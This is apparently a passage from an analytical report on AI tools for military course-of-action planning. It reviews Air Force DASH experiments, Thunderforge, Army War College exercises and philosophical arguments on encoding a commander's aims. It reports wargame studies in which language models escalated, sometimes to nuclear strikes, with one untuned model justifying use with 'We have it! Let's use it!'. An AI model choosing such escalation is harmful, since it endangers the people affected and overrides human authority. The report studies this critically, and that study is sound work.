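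Goecks and Waytowich ran the plans repeatedly in the simulator and recorded the game score and the losses on each side. They compared the results with those of programs that had learned the scenario by trial and error, and reported that COA-GPT produced sound plans much faster.

A person could then correct a plan in ordinary English. In the published example, the commander told COA-GPT to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation and to leave only the scouts at one of the bridges. The revised plans followed these instructions, which Goecks and Waytowich counted as better alignment with the commander's intentions. Such easy correction is useful, but both comments concerned method, and the scoring rule stayed the same whatever the commander said. If she had asked for fewer losses and accepted a slower advance, a plan that obeyed her might have scored worse.

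The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* now describes COA-GPT as a scientific platform that researchers use in regular experiments with soldiers to study how people and AI plan together.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The most publicised recent tests are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each, software teams have about two weeks in Las Vegas to build a tool for one part of battle management, and military crews solve problems with and without such tools. A larger version in May 2026, called MASH, combined several tools.

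| Experiment | Problems | People alone | With software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Various, from strikes to refuelling | Baseline | Twice as many problems addressed, three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choosing weapons for targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Drafting courses of action | About 19 minutes; 48% viable and valid | Under a minute; 97% viable and valid for the best tool |
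| MASH, May 2026 | Identifying targets, choosing weapons, drafting courses of action | 1 task an hour | 5 or 6 tasks an hour |

Breaking Defense reported that, in the Air Force's initial analysis of DASH 1, the machines made about as many errors as the people.

In DASH 2, the tools had to find the best available weapon to destroy an already identified target, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). The crews therefore started with both a target and the aim of destroying it. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. That is too many for a commander to read, so a person or a tool still has to choose among them.

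The Department of War said the software was about as accurate as people. It also described a case in which one adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to over 90. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the software's errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right sensor in certain weather (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025).

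DASH 3 came closer to testing how software handles intent. Seven teams built tools, and American, Canadian and British personnel took part. The problems included moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included the commander's intent and spreadsheets of missile statistics. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, says that a course of action should align with the commander's intent, but the results it reports are for viability and tactical validity. It doesn't explain how the graders applied those terms or how many plans they graded, so it's unclear whether intent affected the grades.

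The gap between 97 and 48 per cent also needs some care, because it compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, offered further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the crews under stress and outside their normal training, with unclassified stand-ins for their usual data. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Drafting courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan.

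Ohlund added that the company behind the best tool had first put the briefing's spreadsheets into a standard form and "translated all the narratives". If the commander's intent was among those narratives, the company's staff had interpreted it before the software used it. That would be good engineering, but the staff would then deserve some of the credit for understanding the intent.

The figures for MASH come from one officer's account in the Taiwanese report *美空軍與太空軍聯手AI實驗 決策效率提升數倍* (Sun Media, 2026). Ohlund said the analysis was still under way but early trends showed much faster decisions (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*). Henley's official announcement, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (2026), also presents speed as the reason for the experiment.

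The DASH experiment most relevant to unsettled aims is a later one, which Edwards (2026) covered in September in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. The organisers changed the rules of engagement while the crews were working, and Ohlund spoke of "complex, ambiguous problems" with no perfect answer, in which people had to weigh trade-offs (Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*). But rules of engagement are constraints, so when they change, a tool can drop the plans the new rules forbid and keep planning for the same aim. Ohlund was also describing problems for the crews, and Henley gives no scores to show how the software handled them.

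### Thunderforge and the 36 per cent

DASH deals with decisions that take minutes. Thunderforge, a programme of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, is for headquarters that plan whole campaigns, where the aims are more likely to be unsettled. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Thunderforge would automate staff work, help to draft plans and run wargames of alternative courses of action. The main contractor is Scale AI. Its announcement, *Thunderforge AI for American Defense*, names the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe as the first users.

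Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page offering an e-book, promises that the programme will cut "strategic and operational planning time" by 36 per cent. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an item about the same e-book, reports that in "independent testing by a leading defense research organization", planning teams completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster than control groups, with output at least as good.

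Neither page gives the organisation, the number of teams, the problem they worked on or the standard for good output. The result may be sound, but readers can't judge that from what Scale AI has published there. The two descriptions also differ. Mission analysis is one stage of planning, and if it took a quarter of the total time, finishing it in 36 per cent less time would shorten the whole process by 9 per cent.

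Mission analysis is also when the harbour staff should discover that "restore safe passage" does not settle which plan to choose. A staff can finish early because software helped them find that gap, or because a fluent draft made it easy to miss. Graders who looked for a complete, well-organised product might give both staffs the same mark. To tell them apart, the testers would have to plant gaps in the orders and count how many each staff found.

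Smaller trials also provide limited evidence. In a trial published in Small Wars Journal, 14 students did mission analysis by the standard method while two others built AI agents to do it on a Palantir platform. With only one team using each method, any difference in results could be due to the people rather than the method. War on the Rocks reported that students on a joint planning course used an AI tool most during mission analysis, but the evidence on the quality of its answers came from the students themselves.

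In an account from the Modern War Institute, the software extracted relevant points from documents and produced a structured draft, while officers still had to validate the essential tasks and judge the assumptions and risks. According to the account, such a draft is a great help to a tired staff facing a deadline, which seems right. A team at the Army War College found that a draft can also make it harder to think of alternatives.

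### The Army War College exercises

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe two exercises from July 2025 that used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

On 18 July, officers on a course for theatre army staffs played a game set in the Pacific. The organisers had discouraged one team from using Donovan at the outset, but the team asked it for a solution as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked reasonable but ignored limits on resources. The team realised this half an hour into play, yet one member still defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

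The other exercise, on 1 July, bears more directly on aims. New Army strategists had to propose American policy after a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's initial recommendation. The facilitator then pointed out that the students had never mentioned Taiwan or wider American interests in the region. Taiwan did not appear in the scenario or in Donovan's output either.

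This omission is like that of the harbour's fuel tanks, which the governments would hate to lose but nobody had listed. Wilcox and Metcalf blame the kind of reasoning that language models do, but a simpler possibility is that nobody asked about Taiwan. A current model would very probably name it if a student asked which American interests a harsh response might endanger. The difference in aggressiveness is also hard to interpret, because the comparison is between Donovan's first draft and a proposal that the students had spent the exercise discussing.

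Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence "anecdotal and experiential". They do not report the number of teams or any controlled comparison, and GPT-4o was already more than a year old at the time. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, also found Donovan weak at calculation and at reasoning about geography. Newer models may well have overcome those weaknesses. But better software could make people more likely to defer to plans they know are flawed, as the officer did, because they will have more reason to trust it.

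### Language models with national goals

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran simulations in which the same language model played all eight imaginary countries. Each country had a description of its history, situation and aims. On each of 14 simulated days, the model chose each country's moves from 27 actions, ranging from sending messages to using nuclear weapons. Another language model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, which started with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis.

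All five models escalated to some degree, even from the peaceful start, and tended to build up arms. Their outputs cited deterrence, and sometimes the advantage of striking first, as reasons. So the models had added a theory of how to achieve the loosely stated national goals. Nuclear attacks were rare. The worst behaviour came from a version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm, which gave "We have it! Let's use it!" as one reason for a nuclear strike.

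No people played this game, so it can't establish whether language models are more warlike than human strategists, many of whom also believe in deterrence. In another study, Max Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play advisers to the American president in a fictional crisis with China, and asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to simulate such teams. People and models broadly agreed at a high level but differed significantly in the actions they chose. The models also differed from one another in how much violence they treated as appropriate when following strategic instructions that left this open.

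Wording had uneven effects in these studies. Lamparth and colleagues told the models that the players were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, and found no significant difference in what the simulated teams did. Yet when Aryan Shrivastava and colleagues asked five models for free-text advice in a similar crisis, rewording the question without changing its meaning often altered the advice more than the models' built-in randomness did. In 2025 Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter returned to Rivera's design and substantially reduced escalation with two simple, non-technical changes. A staff can't predict from these results which phrases in an order will change a model's recommendation, but it can reword the order several times and check whether the recommendation stays the same.

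Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a study with newer models in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence.

In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost, but when the game had a fixed end it escalated sharply and won most of the time. It may have been pursuing the same aim in both cases, since a deadline gives a losing player a reason to gamble when later moves can no longer repair the position. The games rewarded prevailing over the rival and did not separately score the deaths a nuclear strike would cause, so how much those deaths counted was left to the models. No people played, so the study can't show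 whether human players would have given the deaths more weight under the same rules. All three models tested have since been superseded.

### A test with an unsettled aim

A grader who checks only feasibility would pass all three harbour plans, so a tool could choose among them at random and still be fast and score 100 per cent. The DASH and CADET results therefore provide very little evidence of how the tools would treat the aim "restore safe passage". DARPA's In the Moment trials used problems without an agreed answer, but they fitted each decision aid to one person's existing priorities.

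A better test would give the same harbour problem to planning tools and to human staffs, with four versions of the guidance.

| Version | Guidance | What the testers look for |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | "Restore safe passage. Relief comes first." | A plan, with no question about priorities |
| Silent | "Restore safe passage." | A question about priorities, or a plain statement of the choice |
| Conflicting | One government wants ships in at once; another forbids its crews to enter unsurveyed water | A report of the conflict before any ranking |
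| Changed | "Relief comes first" until day 3, then "The ceasefire comes first" | A fresh look at plans rejected on day 1 |

The clear version is there to keep a tool from doing well by asking about everything. An umpire plays the higher headquarters and answers only the questions the tool or staff ask.

In the silent version, the umpire draws one of the three harbour readings at random and keeps it secret. The testers can then score the recommendation by its regret under that reading, without agreeing on the best plan. A tool that always recommends clearance would have an average regret of 0.073, and one that always recommends negotiation would have 0.067. Suppose each question takes a day, and each day adds 0.01 to the regret. A tool that asks which reading is right and follows the answer would have a regret of only 0.01. One that asks ten questions before reaching the useful one would have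 a higher regret than a tool that never asks.

In some runs the umpire should reply that the wording is "as agreed" and refuse to say more, so that asking again gains nothing. A good planner would then propose first steps that suit every reading of the wording and indicate when the commander will need a decision.

The changed version needs a control group that receives an irrelevant message on day 3, such as the name of a new harbourmaster. Otherwise, a tool that rewrites its plan after any message would seem responsive. The testers could also deliver the change as a minister's remark to a newspaper instead of an order. The tool should then ask whether the guidance has changed, and it should lose marks if it switches plans immediately.

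In a similar test in 2025, Sanidhya Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed details from requests to fix software and let AI agents question a simulated user. The models had trouble telling complete instructions from incomplete ones, but performed much better when they asked questions. Current models may be better at noticing missing details. In those tasks, however, the missing details always existed, as they do when the harbour commander's governments have decided but haven't told her. The "as agreed" reply is needed to test what a tool does when no answer exists.

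The testers would need about 40 runs of each tool to distinguish one that asks half the time from one that asks 80 per cent of the time. The software runs would cost little, but they should use different scenarios, because repeating the harbour scenario 40 times would mostly measure how the tool handles that one harbour. Testing 40 human staffs would be expensive, so the Air Force could collect the human results gradually by adding one problem with a planted conflict to each DASH, where crews and tools already work from the same written intent.

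## Deciding what to encode and what to leave to people

Even if a planning tool flagged the gap in "restore safe passage", the harbour commander would still have to decide how much of an answer to put into the software. Some writers think the purposes of a large operation can't be encoded in software at all. They give quite different reasons, some of which have held up better than others as AI has improved.

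### Aims that people work out by acting

The objective "restore safe passage" is underspecified in much the same way as Aramis, a transport system on which French government bodies and their contractor Matra Transport spent about half a billion francs in the 1970s and 1980s. A passenger would sit down, enter a destination and arrive without stopping or changing. In *Specificationism*, Millgram (2008) imagines someone who hears this description and wants Aramis built. He writes that the right answer is "build what?" Nobody could ask suppliers to bid on a part until designers had finished deciding what Aramis was.

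This suggests an argument against encoding the aims of an operation:

1. To rank any two plans, software needs an aim specific enough to decide between them.
2. People make a large aim that specific only by working on it and finding out what it would take and what else it would bring about.
3. They find out much of this after the operation has begun.
4. So no complete ranking exists at the start for anyone to encode.

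The American philosopher John Dewey defended something like the second premise in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922). He thought an end is a foreseen consequence that someone uses to direct what they are doing now. People threw things before they had targets, and they made targets because they liked the results. A wish to fly like a bird became an aim only when someone studied how birds stay up and looked for the means to do the same. On this account, the harbour governments have expressed a wish, and the first week of surveying and talking will help turn it into an aim. Dewey also thought that people who fix on a single end miss an action's other consequences, as a staff would if it scored plans on tonnage alone.

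Aristotle seems to disagree, since he wrote that we deliberate about what is "toward the end" and not about ends. Aurel Kolnai replied in "Deliberation Is of Ends" (1962) that people deliberate mainly when their ends compete, and that finding the means to a fixed end is closer to calculation. Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, read Aristotle's phrase more broadly. It can refer to a means that brings about a settled end, as a drug relieves pain, or to a constituent, something whose existence counts as part of the end.

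That distinction affects the scoring rule. Suppose pilots from both parties to the ceasefire guide the relief ships in together. If this is only a means to a longer ceasefire, the software should credit it for the extra months it will probably bring, and should score any other arrangement that brings as many months equally. But if working together is part of what the governments mean by a ceasefire that holds, the software should give it points of its own. The first view affects P, the forecast, and the second affects U, the score. The staff can't use data about past ceasefires to decide which view to take.

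They also need a way to tell a reasonable interpretation from an arbitrary one, a problem Henry Richardson raised in his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*. In *Specifying ends*, Richardson (1994) treats specification as an alternative both to deducing an action from a rule and to looking for means. Under the conditions he set out in a 1990 article, a new norm specifies an old one, roughly, if whatever fully satisfies the new norm also satisfies the old one, and if the new norm adds relevant detail about who, what, where, when, why or how. Battle Management Language uses nearly the same questions to build an order.

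"No relief ship may be lost" and "the first ship must arrive within five days" could both pass that test. Richardson adds a standard of coherence, by which the better specification is the one that, after reflection, fits and supports the person's other commitments. The harbour staff can use this standard to reject an interpretation of "safe" that ignores people in small boats. If several interpretations still remain, somebody has to choose between them.

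The best reply to the argument is that software doesn't need a complete ranking. It can work with a partial one, in which plan *a* ranks above plan *b* only if every reading still under consideration scores it higher:

*a* ≻ *b* if V*ᵣ*(*a*) > V*ᵣ*(*b*) for every *r* in R

Under the three harbour readings, this rule doesn't rank any of the original plans above another. It does rank the plan in which both parties help clear a single lane above ordinary clearance, because the single-lane plan scores higher under every reading (0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, against 0.58, 0.62 and 0.62). If the governments then rule out the ceasefire-first reading, the single-lane plan also ranks above negotiation.

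Filling in an aim only rules out some readings of it, so it can add comparisons to a partial ranking but cannot reverse any. The staff can therefore encode what is settled on the first day and add to it with each later decision. Replacing an aim, however, can reverse existing comparisons. If the governments decided that only safety mattered, clearance would again rank above the single lane, 0.80 to 0.75.

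A partial ranking still can't cover a consequence that nobody listed, and Dewey would have expected people to discover some by acting. But the second premise isn't true of every operation. The 1991 coalition knew before it attacked that it wanted the Iraqi army out of Kuwait.

### A coalition with no ranking of its own

Even if every government knew exactly what it wanted, the force as a whole might not have a ranking of its aims. Suppose three governments support the force. Government A puts relief first, and B wants to balance relief and safety. C is paying for much of the relief but has sent no crews, and it gives safety no weight.

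| Government | Weights (relief, safety, ceasefire) | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Escort (0.68) | Clear (0.58) | Negotiate (0.50) |
| B | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | Clear (0.62) | Negotiate (0.60) | Escort (0.57) |
| C | 0.45, 0, 0.55 | Negotiate (0.63) | Escort (0.57) | Clear (0.56) |

Governments A and C prefer escorts to clearance, A and B prefer clearance to negotiation, and B and C prefer negotiation to escorts. Each government's preferences are consistent, but the majority's are circular, and no scoring rule can reproduce circular preferences. If the governments vote on two plans and then put the winner against the third, the plan left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result.

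The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the trouble is not confined to majority voting. His theorem concerns any rule that turns the rankings of two or more members into a group ranking of at least three options. It might seem reasonable to ask four things of such a rule:

- **Unrestricted domain:** it produces a complete and consistent group ranking whatever the members' own rankings are.
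- **Unanimity:** if every member prefers *a* to *b*, so does the group.
- **Independence:** the group's order of *a* and *b* depends only on how the members order those two.
- **No dictator:** no member's preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting fails the first, as the harbour governments have found. Adding up ranks, as many staffs do in a decision matrix, fails independence, because a third plan can change the order of the other two.

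The argument against encoding a coalition's aims is then:

1. A scoring rule for the coalition has to express the coalition's ranking.
2. Its members rank the plans differently, and none of them may dictate to the others.
3. No rule that meets Arrow's other conditions can turn every set of rankings into a single consistent one.
4. So the coalition may have no ranking to encode.

This problem does not always arise. If C held the ceasefire-first reading instead, with weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, clearance would beat each of the other plans by two votes to one. Arrow's theorem rules out a method that always works, but many actual disagreements are easier to resolve than the worst case.

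A single headquarters can have the same difficulty. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described companies as coalitions whose members never fully reconcile their goals. Departments handle their own parts of a problem, and managers accept results that are good enough on each goal and attend to conflicting goals at different times. At the harbour, supply officers might track the tonnage while legal advisers watch the ceasefire lines, and crew safety might get everyone's attention for a week after an accident. A program that scores all three together would force these people to settle a conflict they have so far left unresolved. That could expose a serious mistake or start an argument that delays the ships.

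Armed forces have a chain of command, so the governments could let the harbour commander choose, and the staff could encode her ranking. She would then be a dictator in Arrow's technical sense, which is acceptable. But her authority extends only as far as the governments have delegated it, and governments that contribute forces commonly keep a veto over how a commander uses them. NATO's governments decide by consensus. This avoids both a dictator and cyclic rankings, but it no longer guarantees a complete ranking. At the harbour, the three governments don't unanimously prefer any plan to any other.

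Another reply is that Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings, while the governments' scores also show how strongly each one prefers one plan to another. Averaging the scores in the table gives 0.607 for escorts, 0.585 for clearance and 0.577 for negotiation, which ranks the plans without a cycle. Cardinal scores escape the theorem if a point for one government is comparable with a point for another, but Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that the impossibility returns without such comparisons.

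As with the readings, the choice of scale can change the result. If each government's favourite plan scores 1 and its least favourite scores 0, the averages become 0.40 for escorts, 0.48 for clearance and 0.53 for negotiation, which reverses the earlier ranking. The staff could encode a scale if the governments agreed on one.

### Cheaper forecasts and the demand for judgement

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) accept that armed forces can automate a good deal, but expect this to make people more important. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction fills in missing information (P in the formula for ranking plans), and judgement specifies how much each result is worth (U). They call defining the utility function the "consummate act of judgment".

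Their argument comes from economics:

1. A decision needs both prediction and judgement.
2. AI makes prediction cheaper, so organisations will use more of it.
3. When a product gets cheaper, demand for whatever people use with it rises, as cheap bread raises demand for butter.
4. In war, commanders can seldom specify their judgements once and apply them to every case.
5. So AI increases the need for human judgement.

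The fourth premise matters because when someone can specify a judgement in advance, the task is automated instead, and one decision at the top then covers thousands of cases. Goldfarb and Lindsay sort military work by whether the judgement can be specified in advance and by the supply of data. This report adds the harbour examples to their scheme.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
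| **Clear judgement** | Automation works well, as in logistics. *Scheduling cranes on the quay* | Automation is risky, as in targeting. *Identifying mines in a badly charted channel* |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together, as in planning. *Comparing plans after a full survey* | People have the advantage, as in strategy. *Deciding what the ceasefire is worth* |

The harbour figures give the argument some support. If the staff's forecasts were too poor to distinguish the three plans, learning which reading the governments held would be worth nothing, because it couldn't change the choice. With the forecasts they have, it is worth 0.067. Better information about the plans has made information about the aim more valuable. It can also have the opposite effect, since a forecast may show that one plan is best under every reading, and then nobody needs to choose between readings.

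Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that commercial AI depends on good data and clear judgement, both of which may be scarce in war. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, attributes this difference between commerce and war to institutions. Companies operate under laws, with steady records and many similar cases on which to train a system, and war tends to undermine all of these. On that view, a port during a ceasefire should suit AI better than a battle, because shipping schedules, insurance and port rules already define much of what counts as normal.

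The most serious objection to the 2020 argument is that software can predict judgements too. DARPA's In the Moment aids do this when they infer a medic's priorities from his earlier choices. If a commander has made 200 similar decisions, a program may be able to predict the next one, and easier prediction would then replace some of her judgement instead of increasing the demand for it. But a program can infer only a priority that somebody already holds, so if her governments have not formed one, it can predict only what they might eventually say.

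Goldfarb and Lindsay were less right to say that AI is of little help with political preferences and moral values. A current language model can help people form a judgement by listing several readings of "safe passage", pointing out that a draft order ignores the fuel tanks, and explaining to a minister what each choice would sacrifice. Their conclusion still holds, because somebody has to adopt one of the readings.

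They also expect that if software becomes good at solving a problem, an intelligent adversary will try to change the problem, for instance by presenting targets that are harder to justify attacking. At the harbour, a party that wanted to delay the convoys could encourage families to fish in the channel. The routing software might easily steer the ships around the boats, but the commander would have to decide how much danger was acceptable, which her intent had not covered.

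### Skill at inference and authority to choose

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, make a more sweeping claim about what machines can't do, which depends on the difference between induction and abduction. Induction goes from past cases to a general pattern or the next case, while abduction goes from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. *Interactive computations* (2015) gives the example of a chess player who infers the opponent's probable strategies from the moves so far.

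Suppose fishing boats have avoided the harbour's eastern channel for three days. An analyst could infer by induction that they will probably stay away tomorrow, and by abduction that somebody may have laid mines there, the fish may have moved, or a militia may have begun charging a toll. The commander needs to know which explanation is right, because each calls for a different response.

Hunter and Bowen's argument runs as follows:

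1. Command decisions in war require abduction.
2. Machine learning relies on induction.
3. Induction can't do the work of abduction, however much data or computing power is available.
4. So machine learning will remain of limited use in command.

The first premise is plausible, and many people shared the general view of AI behind the others. *Knowledge Engineering in Chemistry* (2022) reported broad agreement that abduction was the hardest form of reasoning to implement in AI.

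By late 2026 that view is hard to maintain. When an unfamiliar program crashes, AI systems routinely propose causes, design tests to distinguish them and fix the fault. They have also settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades, in some cases by constructing an object no mathematician had found. If an officer described the fishing boats to a current model, it would suggest mines or a toll as explanations and list what to check next.

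Hunter and Bowen limited their claim to "narrow" AI and treated general AI as science fiction, with no known research programme that could lead to it. They could say that today's systems are no longer narrow, but these systems came from machine learning with more data and computing power, which Hunter and Bowen said would not help. A system that learns by fitting patterns can still produce explanations afterwards. The second and third premises can't both be true in the sense the argument needs.

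An AI's success at debugging is limited evidence that it can infer intentions in war. A programmer can often test a suspected fault in seconds, but a commander may never learn why a warring party moved its guns, and the party may have moved them to mislead her. Generals also find such inferences difficult. MacArthur, for example, was confident that China would stay out of the Korean War, but it intervened.

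Suppose software became better than any general at explaining what both parties were doing. It could predict how each plan would probably turn out, and even which compromise the governments would accept. It would still have no authority to decide how many injuries they should accept for faster relief, just as an exceptionally able staff officer has none. Governments answer to parliaments and voters for that choice, and they keep the right to make it even if they choose badly.

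A government can set a limit on acceptable danger and delegate the work of applying it to software. In doing so it exercises its authority, just as it does when it gives the limit to a captain. Better software is a reason to delegate more of the work of applying such a standard, but it doesn't supply a standard where the government hasn't set one.

### Putting preferences in from the start

In *Synthesized Command & Control*, an essay for Breaking Defense, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose building a commander's intent into the software beforehand, as constraints and weighting functions that govern everything it does. Those who doubt that aims can be encoded often conclude that a person should approve the final decision instead. Annett and Giordano think this comes far too late, because by the time someone has to approve a strike, the software may already have positioned forces and prioritised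 targets in ways that leave few real choices. Requiring approval at every earlier step would sacrifice the speed that makes AI attractive.

They borrow their model from signal processing, where engineers describe a signal by how much of it varies slowly and how much varies quickly. A(*f*) represents the software's behaviour at each frequency *f*. Slow components include the commander's intent and policy limits, and fast ones include reactions to local events. A weighting function W(*f*) strengthens or weakens each component, and the result is S(*f*), the behaviour that actually occurs. If W works like an ordinary filter, then:

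S(*f*) = W(*f*) × A(*f*)

This is still a sketch. S stands for the system's actual behaviour in the main text but for supervisory constraints in the diagram's caption. Annett and Giordano do not explain how to measure the frequency of an intent, and they report no tests.

Their objection to late approval is still sound. At the harbour, a rule against uncleared channels would remove the escort plan before the commander saw a list, so her signature on one of the remaining plans would not show that she had rejected the escort plan. Pfaff (2026) similarly argues in *Fighting with Data* that AI-enabled command systems redistribute thinking between people and machines rather than simply speeding up the old process. If so, a headquarters can't protect human judgement by keeping a single approval step at the same point in the process.

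The proposal is weaker on where the preferences come from. Annett and Giordano say authority shifts to the design and calibration of the software, and they want responsibility to extend to whoever configures it. But if the governments have not settled how to weigh delay against safety, an engineer or a staff officer will choose the number that sets this trade-off, and it will influence thousands of small decisions before anyone sees a recommendation.

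Their model also treats intent as one of the slow components, which the filter preserves while it dampens some of the fast ones. American aims in Korea and Iran sometimes changed within weeks. In signal processing, a sudden permanent change contains both fast and slow components, and a filter that removes the fast ones makes the change gradual. A system that followed the model literally would therefore respond late when a government reversed its aim overnight. Designers could let a new order bypass the filter, but they would have to build that in deliberately.

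### Constraint, range, question or blank

Military analysts have long tried to sort decisions into those for machines and those for people. Tolk and Kunde (2010), in *Decision Support Systems*, describe German Army studies from around 2000 that used a NATO scheme to do this. In a simple decision, "to know is to decide", so a computer could make it. Some other decisions would be just as simple if the missing facts were available, and these can be partly automated. Complex decisions belong to the commander, although software can support her. Tolk and Kunde noticed that commanders most needed help with unique decisions, while the available methods worked best on routine ones.

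The choice at the harbour is complex in this sense, but parts of its aim are clear. Sorting the parts of the aim is more useful than assigning the whole decision to a person or a machine. The arguments above suggest four ways to treat each part.

| Treatment | When to use it | Harbour example |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Someone with authority has set a limit, and no gain elsewhere would justify planning to cross it | Stay out of waters the ceasefire closes |
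| Weight range | Those with authority accept a trade-off and can agree on rough bounds | How many tonnes of relief one avoided injury is worth |
| Question | Nobody has decided, the answer would change the plan, and someone could decide in time | May ships use a partly cleared channel if food runs short? |
| Not encoded | Writing an answer down would do harm, or no measure captures the aim well enough | Whose permission do ships need to enter? |

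The closed waters make a good constraint because the governments have accepted the boundary and the staff can draw it on a chart. The software can then delete every route that crosses the line. If a ship in distress drifts over it, the commander can still decide to send help, because the constraint only prevents the software from planning to go there.

The governments need only agree that avoiding one injury is worth somewhere between about 115 and 200 tonnes of relief, because clearance ranks first throughout that range if safety and the ceasefire carry equal weight. If they can agree only on 120 to 250 tonnes, the software should show both clearance and negotiation, and report that their order reverses at about 200. The staff would need another range for the ceasefire, because giving it the same weight as safety is also a choice.

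For the question of the partly cleared channel, the staff should record what will trigger it, who can answer it, when the answer has to arrive and what the force will do in the meantime. They might have the software raise the question when food stocks ashore fall to ten days' supply, while all three plans are still possible. This meets Annett and Giordano's complaint about timing without inventing a preference. Food ashore will keep running down while the ships are held outside awaiting an answer, so the staff should tell the governments how many days of food will remain if they don't reply.

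On a network that several navies share, an entry naming the party whose permission ships need could do the same damage as a public statement, so the staff should leave it out. The software will then not account for the issue and might rank first a plan that requires ships to apply to one party for entry. People therefore have to read several of the leading plans with the omitted aim in mind, and the software should not issue any of them as orders by itself.

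A stricter standard for calling a channel "cleared" reduces danger but adds delay. Until someone with authority sets a firm limit, the staff should enter the standard as a range rather than a fixed constraint, or refer the question to their superiors.

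## Revising the objective during the operation

By the end of the first week, the harbour staff might have given their software several constraints, a range for each weight and a list of questions for the governments. After that, somebody has to notice when these entries no longer match what the governments want, and somebody has to change them. Armed forces have long experience of revising plans, but much less of revising the rule that software uses to compare those plans.

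### Performance and effectiveness

Military staffs use "assessment" to mean continuously checking whether an operation is making progress. *Operation Assessment* (2026), a manual the American services share, published by the Air Land Sea Space Application (ALSSA) Center, distinguishes two kinds of indicator. A measure of performance shows how well the force carried out an action ("Are we doing things right?"). A measure of effectiveness compares observations over time to show whether the situation is changing as the commander wants ("Are we doing the right things?").

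At the harbour, the length of channel surveyed is a measure of performance, and the number of relief ships unloaded each week is a measure of effectiveness. If the surveyed length increases but the number of ships unloaded doesn't, the force may have chosen the wrong task, or one of the parties may be working against it.

Both measures can also look healthy while the aim itself is out of date. ALSSA gives staffs six general questions to answer:

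- How has the environment changed?
- How effective are our activities in achieving our objectives?
- What made them effective or ineffective?
- Do the changes call for a change in operations?
- What opportunities or risks lie ahead?
- What do we need to do?

None of these directly addresses whether the objective is still the right one, although the manual lets assessors recommend changes to objectives, end states and critical assumptions. Pfaff (2026) argues in *From Reliability to Fit* that conventional staff work in general has a similar weakness, because staffs change how they pursue a goal when earlier attempts fail, but the process does little to make them question the goal. He offers no data, and a staff could fairly reply that choosing goals is its superiors' job. But the staff is often the first to see that a goal no longer makes sense.

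The manual also warns against weighted indices, because a single number can hide important changes in its parts. The harbour software's total score is such an index. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, clearance scores 0.62. If its relief score rises from 0.5 to 0.65 while its ceasefire score falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the total is still 0.62, and a commander who sees only the total will not learn that the ceasefire is in trouble. The software should show her each attribute separately.

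### When a new plan is not enough

Most surprises require only a change of plan. American staffs usually make such changes through a fragmentary order, which contains only what is new. The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), a guide to division planning, calls any plan "an interim product". It describes daily fragmentary orders and a daily briefing that works like a small mission analysis. Under ALSSA's manual, the commander can reconvene the planners to write a new plan if the current one no longer serves as a basis for action.

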